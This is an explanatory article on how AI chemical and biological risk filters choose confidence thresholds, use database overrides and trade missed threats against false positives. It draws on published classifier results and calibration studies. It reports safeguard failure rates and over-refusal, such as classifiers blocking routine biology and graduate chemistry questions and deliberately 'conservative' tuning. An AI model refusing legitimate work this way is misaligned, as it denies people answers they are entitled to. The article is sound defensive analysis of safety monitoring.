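# Confidence thresholds and database overrides in filters for chemical and biological content

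## What a chemical and biological risk filter decides

A chemical and biological risk filter is a system that flags text as a chemical or biological risk and triggers an action in response. Companies that offer large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, run these filters because a capable model could help someone build a weapon. Most filters use a classifier, a lookup, or both. The classifier, usually a smaller AI model, gives each piece of text a confidence score, usually from 0 to 1, with higher scores indicating risk more strongly. The lookup compares the substances, organisms or genetic sequences named in the text with lists of known hazards. Their results sometimes conflict, so the designer has to decide in advance how the filter should handle those cases.

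Filters can sit at several points around a model. For ChatGPT agent, a 2025 system that browses the web and operates other software on a user's behalf, OpenAI scans user messages, calls to external tools and the final answer. Tool calls matter because an AI agent can use them to take actions. In *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools*, Bran, Cox and colleagues (2023) connected a model to a robotic chemistry laboratory and made every synthesis request first pass a check for controlled chemicals. Developers can also run a filter over documents before training and leave out whatever it flags.

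The filter is separate from the model's own refusals. For GPT-5.6, released in 2026, OpenAI trained the refusals and the classifiers separately so that they would be less likely to fail on the same prompts.

### A question about toothpaste

According to Poison Control's *My child ate toothpaste*, parents seek help more than 10,000 times a year because a child under six has eaten toothpaste, and the small amounts involved are unlikely to be toxic. In a sample call from the Northern New England Poison Center's *Calling the Poison Center*, a parent reads the active ingredient off the tube, 0.24% sodium fluoride. The adviser does a quick calculation and recommends a glass of milk.

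Suppose the parent types the same thing into a chatbot: "My daughter swallowed some toothpaste. The label says sodium fluoride. Will she be all right?" This question is protective, meaning it is about avoiding, detecting or treating harm, but it also names a poison. MedlinePlus, the US National Library of Medicine's health site, lists sodium fluoride first among the poisonous ingredients of toothpaste.

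The classifier comes first. *BioSafe-Guard*, a filter that *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) introduces, shows how a score comes about. A language model trained on biomedical papers converts the prompt into a long list of numbers, and a final layer converts that list into a single risk score. The researchers taught it with 600 examples, half of them requests to design toxins and half requests to design harmless proteins. A question about toothpaste resembles neither group, so a chatbot's operator would want a classifier with broader training. Say that such a classifier gives the parent's question 0.15. (The number is invented, but a low score that is not quite zero seems about right for a message with a child and a poison in it.)

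The filter applies the risk label to anything that scores at or above a threshold set by the operator. The toothpaste question passes at a threshold of 0.5 or 0.9 but gets the label at 0.1. For *BioSafe-Guard*, the choice of threshold hardly mattered because the scores of toxin prompts and benign prompts barely overlapped. This was probably largely because the test material contained two clearly different kinds of protein request.

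The first classifier in the ChatGPT agent filter estimates only whether content concerns biology, not how dangerous it is. Content that scores above the threshold goes to a slower reasoning model, which sorts it into a taxonomy running from weaponization through high-risk dual-use work down to general scientific explanation. The toothpaste question could easily cross the first threshold and still be classified as harmless by the second model.

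The software then picks out the named substance and searches for it on whatever lists the operator has loaded. Sodium fluoride is entry 44 of 91 on the Australia Group's *Export Control List* (2025), which covers precursors, the ingredients for making chemical weapons, so the parent's question produces a database match. According to the same entry, sodium fluoride is not on the schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention, so a filter that searched only those schedules would have found nothing. For biological content, the lookup can cover more than names. The filter in *A Biosecurity Agent for Lifecycle LLM Biosecurity Alignment* (2025) combines lists of virus-related words with a comparison of DNA and protein sequences against a pathogen database.

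The filter now has a low score and a match, and it needs a rule for combining them. *Azure Content Safety*, a Mozilla.ai manual page, describes a tool that calls Microsoft's general-purpose moderation service and counts content as valid only if its severity is below the threshold and no blocklist term has matched. That service screens for hate, sexual content, self-harm and violence, but the same logic applies directly to a chemical filter. Microsoft's sample output includes a matched term with a severity of 0. This kind of blunt rule is a database override. It applies the risk label on a match even when the score is below the threshold, so the toothpaste question would be labeled a chemical risk.

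Other rules would not block the parent. Bran and colleagues' check runs only when someone asks how to make a substance or asks the agent to make it, and the parent has done neither. *ChemGuard-MS* (2026), a filter for chemical requests, does not restrict content when all its valid predictions indicate descriptive or protective use, even if the molecule triggers the screen.

The filter's last step is to act on the label, and the action can vary widely. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* describes a system that blocks the response and starts an automated review, with human review when needed. Bran and colleagues' agent stops work. *ChemGuard-MS* can also send a case to review instead of intercepting it. For Claude Fable 5, launched in June 2026, Anthropic chose a fallback in which a less capable model answers in place of the one the user selected. A parent with a toothpaste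 question loses almost nothing under the fallback, since an older model can recommend a glass of milk just as well, but would get no answer under an outright block.

### Where the lists come from

These lists were drawn up for purposes other than judging questions. The best-known are the three schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans chemical weapons. The *Annex on Chemicals*, published by the OPCW, which implements the treaty, sets out the criteria. Schedule 1 is for chemicals with a history or high potential as weapons and little or no permitted use. Schedule 2 is for chemicals that pose a significant risk and that industry does not make in large commercial quantities. Schedule 3 chemicals also pose a risk, but industry may make them in bulk. Phosgene, a Schedule 3 chemical, was used as a weapon in the First World War and is now used to make plastics, according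 to *Chemical Weapons*, a guide from DFAT, Australia's foreign ministry. The schedules exist so that inspectors know where to apply the treaty's verification measures, and the annex states that they "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons".

The Australia Group is an informal arrangement among governments that coordinate their export licences. Its purpose is to keep exports from contributing to the spread of chemical and biological weapons, according to its *Objectives of the Group*. Its control lists cover precursors, biological agents, plant and animal pathogens, and certain manufacturing equipment, according to its *Activities*. A listing means that an exporter may need a licence for a shipment, such as an industrial consignment of sodium fluoride, but it has no bearing on household toothpaste that contains the same compound.

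The US select agents list names pathogens and toxins that could severely threaten public, animal or plant health, so that the government can control which laboratories possess, use or transfer them. Some test sets for AI models also use the list. *BioTIER* (2026), a collection of prompts for measuring whether models refuse dangerous biology requests, marks the prompts that concern a select agent, but separately from their risk category. Controlled-drug schedules group drugs by their potential for abuse and their accepted medical use, so that the law can regulate prescribing, manufacture and sale. They include many ordinary prescription medicines.

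### Four outcomes and four rates

Content is either dangerous or harmless, and the filter either labels it or does not, so there are four possible outcomes. The table shows them with made-up counts for a filter that screens a million questions, 100 of them dangerous.

| | Filter applies the risk label | Filter does not apply the label |
|---|---|---|
| **Dangerous content** | Caught threat: 95 | False negative, or missed threat: 5 |
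| **Harmless content** | False positive: 9,999 | Harmless content let through: 989,901 |

The base rate is the share of content that is dangerous before any filtering, here 100 in a million, or 0.01%. Recall is the share of dangerous content that the filter labels, 95 ÷ (95 + 5), or 95%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless content that the filter labels, 9,999 ÷ (9,999 + 989,901), or 1%. Precision is the share of labelled content that is dangerous, 95 ÷ (95 + 9,999), or slightly less than 1%.

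Precision is this low because dangerous questions are so rare. The filter catches nearly all of them and mislabels only one harmless question in a hundred, but harmless questions are about ten thousand times as common, so more than 99 of every 100 questions it labels dangerous are harmless. Recall and the false-positive rate each use a single row of the table, while precision combines both rows and therefore depends on the base rate. If one question in ten were dangerous, a filter with the same recall and false-positive rate would have a precision of about 91%.

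For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI set the threshold of the first classifier to reach a recall of at least 0.95 for biology-related content, and reported a recall of 0.960 and a precision of 0.737. Roughly a quarter of what that classifier passed on was therefore unrelated to biology, which does little harm because the second stage can correct it. The second stage, the reasoning model, had a recall of 0.838 and a precision of 0.647. It missed about one in six of the items it should have labelled, and about a third of its labels were wrong. OpenAI deliberately filled that test with difficult cases, so the recall may well be higher in ordinary traffic. The precision could be higher or lower, because ordinary questions are easier but dangerous ones are also much rarer. OpenAI says it accepts the lower precision in order to catch more dangerous interactions.

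Operators can use both components to address these errors. Microsoft advises customers to try a different severity threshold for either false positives or false negatives. It also suggests blocklists for false negatives, but not for false positives, which a blocklist can't correct because it can only add labels.

### Content that belongs in both rows

The table depends on someone being able to tell dangerous content from harmless content. The text alone often doesn't show which it is when the knowledge is dual-use, meaning it can be used for both good and harm. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two medical examples. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen the vaccine is meant to protect against. The blood-pressure drug captopril came from research in which scientists isolated the toxic components of snake venom that make a victim's blood pressure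 crash. A request for help with either project could look much the same whether it came from a drug developer or a poisoner.

A company therefore has to decide where dual-use content belongs, and its error rates depend on that decision. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. In August 2026 it rewrote the classifier's rules with more detailed exemptions for benign uses and retrained it, which reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still fall back, because Anthropic counts them as dual-use and wants them blocked. A virologist with an honest question will see that as a false positive, but Anthropic counts it as a correct label. Two companies' published false-positive rates are comparable only if they classify dual-use content in about the same way.

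### Two meanings of "conservative"

At launch, Anthropic described Fable 5's safeguards as tuned "conservatively", meaning that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. OpenAI likewise calls its biological policy conservative because it expects the policy to refuse too much rather than too little. In both cases, a conservative filter blocks whenever it is unsure. Statisticians and machine-learning researchers often use the word in the opposite sense, for a classifier that gives a positive label only on strong evidence. An engineer asked to make the filter "more conservative" could therefore reasonably raise or lower the threshold.

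A high threshold labels only content the classifier flags with high confidence, while a low threshold also labels content it flags with less confidence. The additional content includes what Anthropic calls a safety margin, which is content that is very likely benign but is still blocked.

Many designs pair a high threshold with a database override, which makes sense only if a database match carries information about danger that the score has missed. An operator who sets the threshold at 0.9 has chosen to let doubtful content through, presumably because most of it is harmless. The override then blocks some of that content, along with some low-scoring content, such as a question about toothpaste with a score of 0.15.

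## When high confidence should be required

An operator who sets the threshold at 0.9 implicitly judges how bad each kind of error is. A standard formula from decision theory calculates a threshold from how bad the two errors are. For catastrophic hazards, the result is far below 0.9, so a high threshold for them needs a different justification.

### The threshold that minimizes expected cost

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, sets out the rule behind the formula: choose the label with the lowest expected cost, which is the cost of each possible outcome weighted by its probability. Suppose a question has probability p of being dangerous. If the filter lets it through, the expected cost is p × C_miss, where C_miss is the cost of a missed threat. If the filter labels it and blocks the answer, the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_block, where C_block is the cost of a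 false positive. Labelling is the cheaper choice when

p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_block

Collecting the terms in p gives p × (C_block + C_miss) > C_block, so the threshold t is

t = C_block / (C_block + C_miss)

This version assumes that correct decisions have zero cost. Only the ratio of the two error costs matters, so the operator can measure them in dollars, minutes or any other unit. Feng, Zhou and Tong (2020) give the same formula in *Imbalanced classification* and note that it reduces to 0.5 when the two costs are equal.

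If a missed threat is 99 times as bad as a false positive, t is 1 ÷ (1 + 99), or 0.01, so the filter should label anything with more than a 1% chance of being dangerous. By the same formula, a threshold of 0.9 implies that C_block is nine times C_miss, meaning that wrongly blocking a harmless question is nine times as bad as helping someone with a weapon. A ratio like that suits some filters, such as the spam filters Feng and colleagues mention, because losing a real email is much worse than seeing an advertisement. It would be very hard to defend for a filter that screens for nerve agents.

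A filter with a low threshold will often block questions that are probably harmless. Elkan illustrates this with a bank that approves or refuses card payments. Approving a fraudulent payment costs the bank the full amount, and approving a legitimate one earns it 2%. Refusing a legitimate payment costs $20 because it annoys the customer, while refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20 because it may prevent further fraud. On these figures, the bank should refuse a $10 payment if the probability of fraud is above about 40%. For a $1,000 payment, the threshold is about 4%, so the bank should refuse some payments that are very probably legitimate.

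A risk filter's threshold should depend on how much harm a missed question could do, just as the bank's cut-off depends on the size of the payment. Missing a question about a pathogen that could start a pandemic is far worse than missing one about a poison that could hurt one person. An operator who uses the same threshold for both treats the two mistakes as equally bad.

The formula also works only if p is a real probability, and a confidence score may not be one. The toothpaste question scored 0.15, well above 0.01. If that score were a probability, about one in seven parents who asked the question would be dangerous.

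### Ten dangerous requests in a million

The formula applies to one request at a time. To show how a threshold affects traffic as a whole, this example compares two thresholds for the same classifier on a million requests, 10 of which are dangerous. The recall and false-positive rates are made up, but they show the usual trade-off.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 95% | 70% |
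| False-positive rate | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| Dangerous requests caught, on average | 9.5 | 7 |
| Dangerous requests missed, on average | 0.5 | 3 |
| False positives | about 4,000 | about 100 |
| Precision | 0.24% | 6.5% |

About one label in 420 is correct at the low threshold and about one in 15 at the high threshold, so more than nine in ten labels are wrong even at the high threshold.

The 6.5% precision also shows that most requests scoring above a high threshold can be harmless. If scores were true probabilities, every request labelled at a threshold of 0.9 would have at least a 90% chance of being dangerous, and precision could not fall below 90%. Depending on the classifier, a score threshold of 0.9 can therefore correspond to a probability threshold of a few percent or less.

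Counting mistakes doesn't help in choosing between the two thresholds, because a filter that labelled nothing would make the fewest mistakes and miss every threat. It would make only 10, compared with 103 at the high threshold and about 4,000 at the low one.

It is more useful to compare the harm from each threshold's errors. Moving from the high threshold to the low one catches 2.5 more dangerous requests and adds about 3,900 false positives. That is worth doing if a missed threat is at least 1,560 times as bad as a false positive (3,900 ÷ 2.5). Suppose the ratio is 99, as before. If each false positive counts as one unit of harm, the total is 3 × 99 + 100, or 397, at the high threshold and about 4,050 at the low one. The high threshold is much better, even though the formula gives t = 0.01 for this ratio, because very few of the extra requests labeled at the low threshold have close to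 a 1% chance of being dangerous. On average, their chance is about 0.06%. At a ratio of 10,000, the low threshold is better, with a total of about 9,000 compared with 30,100 at the high threshold.

The low threshold is better only if a missed threat is, on average, more than 1,560 times as bad as a false positive. A catastrophe is certainly that bad, but most missed threats don't lead to one. Counting only lost time, an attack that kills 1,000 people who would each have lived another 40 years is as bad as about 4.2 billion false positives that each waste five minutes. If one missed request in a million leads to such an attack, a miss is as bad as about 4,200 false positives, and the low threshold is better. If one in ten million does, a miss is as bad as about 420, and the high threshold is better. I know of no method that could estimate the probability of a miss leading to such an attack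 to within a factor of ten.

### The case for a high threshold

The argument for a high threshold usually starts with how rare threats are. Because they are rare, false positives far outnumber caught threats at both thresholds in the table.

The formula already accounts for rarity through p. When dangerous requests are rare, p is lower for every request, so fewer requests cross any given threshold. The threshold t depends only on the two costs, so raising it because danger is rare counts rarity twice. Rarity does justify a higher threshold when the scores don't reflect it, which can easily happen. *BioSafe-Guard*, for example, was trained on a set in which half the requests were dangerous. Elkan derives a correction for this. A probability of 0.9 that is right for a half-and-half population becomes about 0.00009 in a population with 10 dangerous requests per million.

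Misuse may also not stay rare. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, 2026). Anthropic also cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programs. The base rate may also depend on the filter, since a model with a reputation for weak safeguards would probably attract more people who want to misuse it.

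A second premise is that false positives do harm. Each one fails a user with a legitimate question, and if staff review the labels, 4,000 false positives take far more time than 100. The harm is smaller when the filter sends the question to a fallback model, because the user still gets an answer, which lowers C_block and therefore t. This was part of Anthropic's reasoning for Fable 5. The company expected its broad biology filter to frustrate legitimate users, but it judged that misuse could be catastrophic and that waiting for a better filter would have delayed the model by weeks or months. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the system card*, a commentary on LessWrong, argues that the realistic alternative to getting the older model 5% of the time was getting it 100% of the time.

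That is a good argument for releasing the model with a broad filter, but a weaker one for keeping the filter broad. Elkan shows that measuring all costs from a different baseline doesn't change the best decision. If the baseline is having no access to Fable 5, a user who gets a fallback loses nothing, but one who gets a full answer still gains something, and the difference between the two outcomes is the same under either baseline. Anthropic evidently thought that difference was worth some effort, since it retrained the classifier within weeks to reduce the fallbacks.

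The third premise is that a missed threat does limited damage, perhaps because another safeguard catches it. In the example, the high threshold misses three dangerous requests. A second safeguard that stopped 70% of those would let through 0.9 on average, not far from the 0.5 that the low threshold misses. This works only if the second safeguard does well on the requests the first one misses. Two classifiers with similar training may well miss the same requests, in which case all three would get through.

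Anyone who relies on other layers to justify a high threshold should check that those layers are different in kind. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for this. It compared ordinary classifiers, which are separate language models that read the conversation, with a probe, which uses the internal activations of the model it protects and needs much less compute. The probe's scores agreed less closely with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other. Combining the probe with a separate classifier also caught considerably more than either did alone, while combining two separate classifiers helped only modestly.

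A missed threat might also do little damage because one answer isn't enough to build a weapon. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, illustrate this with a simple model of a project that succeeds only if every step succeeds. They assume that each step has a 95% chance of success with an unrestricted AI model. With the filter in place, they assume that a skilled attacker still gets full detail for 60% of the steps but only partial detail for the rest, which lowers the chance of success at those steps to 50%. Over 50 steps, the filter reduces the attacker's chance of finishing by a factor of about 100,000, even though the attacker gets at least partial help with every step.

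The model depends heavily on the steps being independent. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the steps in real projects are not, and that a person who gets a bad answer can often recover by asking again. The premise also gets weaker as AI models get stronger. If an AI model only repeats what is in textbooks, a threat that the filter misses gives a malicious actor little more than a library would. But Anthropic's assessments of Fable 5 found that it could give such a person capabilities unavailable elsewhere.

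A high threshold is easiest to defend when a label leads to an outright block, the other safeguards catch different things, and the AI model provides little beyond public knowledge. Fable 5 at launch was close to the opposite case, because the model was very capable and the fallback caused users little disruption.

### Setting a ceiling on false positives

All of this requires someone to assign a value to C_miss. Feng and colleagues note that assigning such costs can be "difficult or immoral", and *Tightening Control in Neyman–Pearson Linear Classification* (2026) makes a similar point about medical screening, where some consequences of an error, such as anxiety and pain, are hard to measure precisely. The Neyman-Pearson approach, which comes from statistical hypothesis testing, avoids this problem. The operator sets a maximum rate for one type of error, then minimizes the other within that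 limit.

For a risk filter, this usually means setting the highest false-positive rate the operator will tolerate, then choosing the threshold with the best recall within that limit. The operator doesn't have to estimate how much harm a catastrophe would do. In the example above, a limit of 0.4% allows the low threshold, while a limit of 0.01% requires the high one.

Statisticians normally limit the rate of the worse error. In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) use the example of cancer diagnosis, where the limit applies to telling a cancer patient that they are healthy. A limit on false positives instead controls the milder error, so the number of missed threats depends on how good the classifier is. That number can be large, as *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) shows with data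 on criminal reoffending. The paper proposes letting the classifier leave some cases undecided, which for a risk filter could mean sending them to a human reviewer.

A practical reason for the reversal is that an operator can measure false positives on millions of harmless conversations but has very few real dangerous requests on which to measure recall. Users also notice false positives immediately.

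Choosing a ceiling still implies a judgment about costs. Feng and colleagues show that the best classifier under a ceiling is a threshold on probability, as in the cost formula, so every ceiling corresponds to some ratio of costs. *Neyman-Pearson Multi-class Classification via Cost-sensitive Learning* (2021) uses this kind of connection to solve the ceiling problem by solving the cost problem. An operator who chooses the 0.01% ceiling over the 0.4% one is acting as if a missed threat were less than 1,560 times as bad as a false positive, even if they don't think of the choice that way.

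Keeping to a ceiling is also difficult, because the obvious method of choosing the least strict threshold that meets the ceiling in a sample often leaves the true error rate above it. Tong and colleagues simulated this method 1,000 times with a ceiling of 5% and samples of 1,000 items, and only about half of the resulting classifiers had a true error rate below 5%. A threshold that just meets the ceiling in the sample is about as likely to be slightly too loose as slightly too strict.

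One method is to hold back some examples from training, rank them by score, and choose a threshold strict enough that the chance of exceeding a chosen error ceiling is small. To be 95% sure of staying under a false-positive ceiling of 5%, an operator needs at least 59 held-back harmless examples. For a ceiling of 0.1%, the minimum is about 3,000, which is still easy to collect. A 5% ceiling on missed threats would need at least 59 dangerous examples that resemble what real attackers send, which are much harder to collect.

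The extra strictness lowers recall. *Tightening Control in Neyman–Pearson Linear Classification* notes that a classifier cannot both converge on the ideal one as the data grow and guarantee that it stays under the error ceiling in a finite sample.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which Sharma and colleagues described in January 2025, are a good example of a filter with a ceiling on false positives. One classifier checks the user's message, and another checks the model's answer as it is written, so the filter can stop the answer partway through. A language model generates the classifiers' training examples from a "constitution", a written list of harmful and harmless kinds of content. The harmless part of the chemistry constitution includes common medications, the properties of household chemicals, and the chemistry of personal care products, so the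 filter should not block the toothpaste question.

To set the thresholds, the researchers tried many combinations for the two classifiers. They kept the combination that caught the most attempts to extract chemical-weapons information while staying under three ceilings:

- On longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations, the false-positive rate could rise by at most 0.5 percentage points over the same model without classifiers.
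- On single questions from WildChat, the false-positive rate could be at most 5%.
- On OR-Bench, a benchmark for measuring excessive refusals, the false-positive rate could rise by at most 5 percentage points.

An earlier prototype shows what happens without such limits. Its designers prioritized robustness in both the classifiers and the thresholds. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it, with rewards of up to $15,000, and none of the 113 reports they submitted contained sufficiently detailed answers to all ten test questions. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site, a rate that Sharma and colleagues call impractically high.

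Improved classifiers covering the same subject matter as the prototype (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons) refused about 1.74% of traffic. They also stopped more of a sample of the original attacks than the prototype had, although the attackers had not been targeting the new version.

People usually quote an even lower figure for Constitutional Classifiers, an increase of 0.38 percentage points in refusals. That figure comes from a third system that covered only chemical weapons, so the narrower scope explains at least part of the drop from 1.74% to 0.38%. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, the classifiers added about 19 refusals. In automated tests, the same system blocked more than 95% of attempts to extract chemical-weapons information, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers.

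Sharma and colleagues recalibrated the thresholds, but they also rewrote the constitution, greatly expanded the list of harmless content, generated more training data in more varied forms, and tuned the training settings. They don't report how much each change contributed to the lower refusal rate, so it can't all be credited to better thresholds. They did test the harmless list separately, and including it improved robustness by more than 40%. The list describes what the filter should allow, but it also helps the filter catch more threats, because a classifier that gives harmless questions lower scores can use a lower threshold without exceeding the ceiling.

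Refusals are rare on average but much more common for advanced chemistry questions. The false-positive rate was 1.50% on chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam for AI models, and 26.05% on those from GPQA, a much harder set written at graduate level. In 1,000 WildChat conversations in which ordinary users asked about chemistry, the classifiers blocked 3.4% on top of the 3.6% that the model had already refused. This increase of 3.4 percentage points is about nine times the increase in general traffic.

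A ceiling on general traffic allows this because few conversations involve advanced chemistry. A filter could block a quarter of graduate-level chemistry questions and barely change the average. An operator who cares about chemists would need a separate ceiling for chemistry. Better classifiers would also help. Sharma and colleagues found that, at the same level of robustness, larger classifiers generally had fewer false positives on both sets of questions. They conclude that the small ones don't understand difficult chemistry well enough.

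### The 2026 successor

Anthropic published the next version, Constitutional Classifiers++, in January 2026. From December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, Cunningham and colleagues ran it in a shadow deployment on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, recording its decisions without acting on them. It would have refused 0.05% of requests.

Anthropic compares this with the first system's 0.38%, but the new design probably accounts for only a small part of the difference. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the first design with thresholds that refused 0.1% of WildChat conversations, it refused only 0.073% of production traffic. They paid people to look for weaknesses in each of the four systems they tested. In the table, a serious weakness is any method that got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous test questions.

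| System | Production traffic refused | Serious weaknesses found | Test queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt first design | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| One classifier that reads question and answer together | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Final version, a probe followed by a classifier | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

The later designs all refused less than the first one and had fewer weaknesses per query. Moving a threshold can't reduce both errors, because it always lowers one by raising the other. The ranking among the later designs is much less certain, since the final version's lead is based on a single weakness. The final version refused slightly more than the two before it, but it needed only about 3.5% of the computing power that the first design used for its classifiers.

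The final version has a lower threshold for the probe than for the classifier that follows it, as the cost formula implies. The probe checks every conversation and passes about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, which uses more compute. Fewer than one in a hundred of those conversations end in a refusal. A false positive from the probe adds only a little computing, so C_block is tiny and the threshold can be low. A false positive from the classifier denies the user an answer, so the system needs stronger evidence before it refuses.

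## What a confidence score is worth

Even a well-chosen threshold does little good if the scores are poor. The scores may rank harmless questions above dangerous ones, or they may be poorly calibrated, meaning they don't match how often the questions turn out to be dangerous. A classifier can have either problem without the other, and poor calibration is much easier to fix.

### Ranking and calibration

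The standard measure of ranking quality is the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. The curve plots recall against the false-positive rate at every threshold. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous question scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 1 means that some threshold separates the two groups perfectly, and 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance. An AUC below 0.5 means that harmless questions tend to score higher.

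*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) audited models that return a decision with a confidence score. It found that a correct answer had higher confidence than a wrong one with a probability between 0.80 and 0.96. This probability, the AUC, describes a whole set of questions, so, as the audit points out, it doesn't show that any single answer is correct.

Researchers usually measure calibration with the expected calibration error. They group items with similar scores, find the gap in each group between the average score and the actual frequency, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight.

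In this made-up example, two classifiers score the same 1,000 questions, 100 of which are dangerous.

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Score of every dangerous question | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Score of every harmless question | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| AUC | 1 | 0.5 |
| Calibrated? | No | Yes |
| Questions labelled at a threshold of 0.05 | None | All 1,000 |
| Questions labelled at a threshold of 0.02 | The 100 dangerous ones | All 1,000 |

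Classifier A ranks the questions perfectly, but its scores are far too low, since every question it scores 0.04 is dangerous. If a missed threat is 19 times as bad as a false positive, the cost formula gives a threshold of 0.05. An operator who treats A's scores as probabilities and uses that threshold will miss all 100 dangerous questions, while a threshold of 0.02 would produce no errors.

Classifier B scores every question 0.10, and 10% of the questions are dangerous, so it is perfectly calibrated. At a threshold of 0.05 it labels everything. The cost formula makes that the right decision, since 900 false positives count for less than 100 misses that are each 19 times as bad, but nobody could use a chatbot that blocks every question. At any threshold above 0.10 it labels nothing. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues,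 2026) makes the general point that a constant score equal to the overall frequency has no calibration error but doesn't distinguish between any two items.

An operator could repair Classifier A with a small set of labelled examples, by moving the threshold or rescaling the scores. Rescaling doesn't help Classifier B, because it leaves the order of the scores unchanged.

A high AUC can be misleading for a strict filter, because it averages performance over all false-positive rates, including ones no operator would accept. Suppose 5% of harmless questions score above every dangerous question and the other 95% score below all of them. The AUC is 0.95, but any threshold that catches even one dangerous question has a false-positive rate of at least 5%.

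### Six open classifiers on biology tasks

The most direct evidence on biological content comes from *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation*, by LatchBio, a company that makes software for biologists. In August 2026, LatchBio ran six openly available safety classifiers on 33 threat tasks and 40 routine research tasks from BioSecBench-Refusal, a benchmark for AI agents. Each classifier ran three times on each task, and LatchBio used the majority result.

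Shieldstral, made by the French company Mistral, returns a continuous score and leaves the threshold to the operator. LatchBio gave it a written policy to look for biosecurity risks. Its mean score was 0.005 on the threat tasks and 0.072 on the routine ones. The AUC was 0.41, which is worse than chance, so no threshold helped. A lower threshold would have worked if the only problem had been calibration, as it was for Classifier A. The most accurate threshold flagged nothing, so it got only the 40 routine tasks right out of 73. The most aggressive threshold that LatchBio reports caught 24% of the threats and refused more than half of the routine work.

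LatchBio's sample is too small to support its conclusion that Shieldstral's ranking is backwards. In a test with 33 threats and 40 routine tasks, a score unrelated to danger would produce an AUC between about 0.37 and 0.63 in 95% of cases. The result is still strong evidence against Shieldstral ranking these tasks well.

| Classifier | Threat tasks caught | Routine tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 76% | 55% |
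| gpt-oss-safeguard | 24% | 28% |
| Nemotron | 9% | 12% |
| Shieldstral, most accurate threshold | 0% | 0% |
| Shieldstral, most aggressive threshold | 24% | more than 50% |

Llama Guard 4, from Meta, caught the most threats, but it also refused 55% of the legitimate work. Refusing tasks at random at that rate would have caught about 55% of the threats, so Llama Guard 4 did 21 percentage points better than chance. That margin is uncertain because there were so few tasks. The 95% range is about 59% to 87% for its recall and about 40% to 69% for its refusals of routine work.

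The filter applied its category for weapons of mass harm, which includes biological weapons, 34 times to routine research and only 3 times to threats. It flagged the other threats it caught under a category unrelated to weapons, so the 76% figure probably overstates its ability to detect biological danger.

The routine tasks that the classifiers refused most often all named a well-known disease or hazard. Five of the six classifiers refused a project to control malaria by spreading a gene through wild mosquitoes, and four refused a diagnostic test for Ebola. LatchBio suggests that the classifiers react to the names, which seems plausible. If so, a database match on the same name would add little information beyond the score.

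The test has several other limits:

- Most of the classifiers have general safety training, and only Llama Guard 4's list of categories explicitly mentions biological weapons.
- The tasks were meant for agents that can open attached data files. These classifiers can't, so LatchBio pasted the files into the prompt. WildGuard, one of the six, sometimes responded with repeated fragments of text instead of a verdict.
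- LatchBio employees helped to write the benchmark, so the company was testing other developers' products on its own material.
- Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026), in *BioSecBench-Refusal*, made the threat tasks deliberately hard, and they caution that the routine tasks are not "perfectly safe". Some of the refusals may therefore be defensible.

These limits make the percentages a poor guide to ordinary chatbot traffic. *BioSafe-Guard*'s scores for toxin requests and harmless requests barely overlapped in its own test. But an AUC describes a classifier's performance on a particular set of test items, so the difference between classifiers' results may have as much to do with the tasks as with the classifiers.

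### How well calibrated are guard models?

A guard model is a language model trained to classify prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine of them on 12 public datasets. They compared each model's confidence in its verdicts with how often those verdicts were right. The gap between the two is the calibration error, and the lowest average for any model was 14.4% for prompts and 11.4% for responses. The errors were mostly overconfidence, and several models gave most of their verdicts with a confidence above 90%.

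Calibration error varied widely between datasets. WildGuard had the lowest average error for prompts, but its error was 4.4% on one dataset and 33.8% on another, so an operator who checked only the first would have thought it well calibrated.

Liu and colleagues also tried to correct the scores. One common method, temperature scaling, divides the model's raw outputs by a constant before converting them to probabilities. A constant above 1 pulls the probabilities towards 0.5, which makes an overconfident model's scores less extreme. They chose the constant on one dataset and applied it to the others. WildGuard's average error on prompts fell only from 14.4% to 14.0%. The error of MD-Judge, the best model on responses, rose from 11.4% to 14.5%. Other methods reduced the error for some models but increased it for others.

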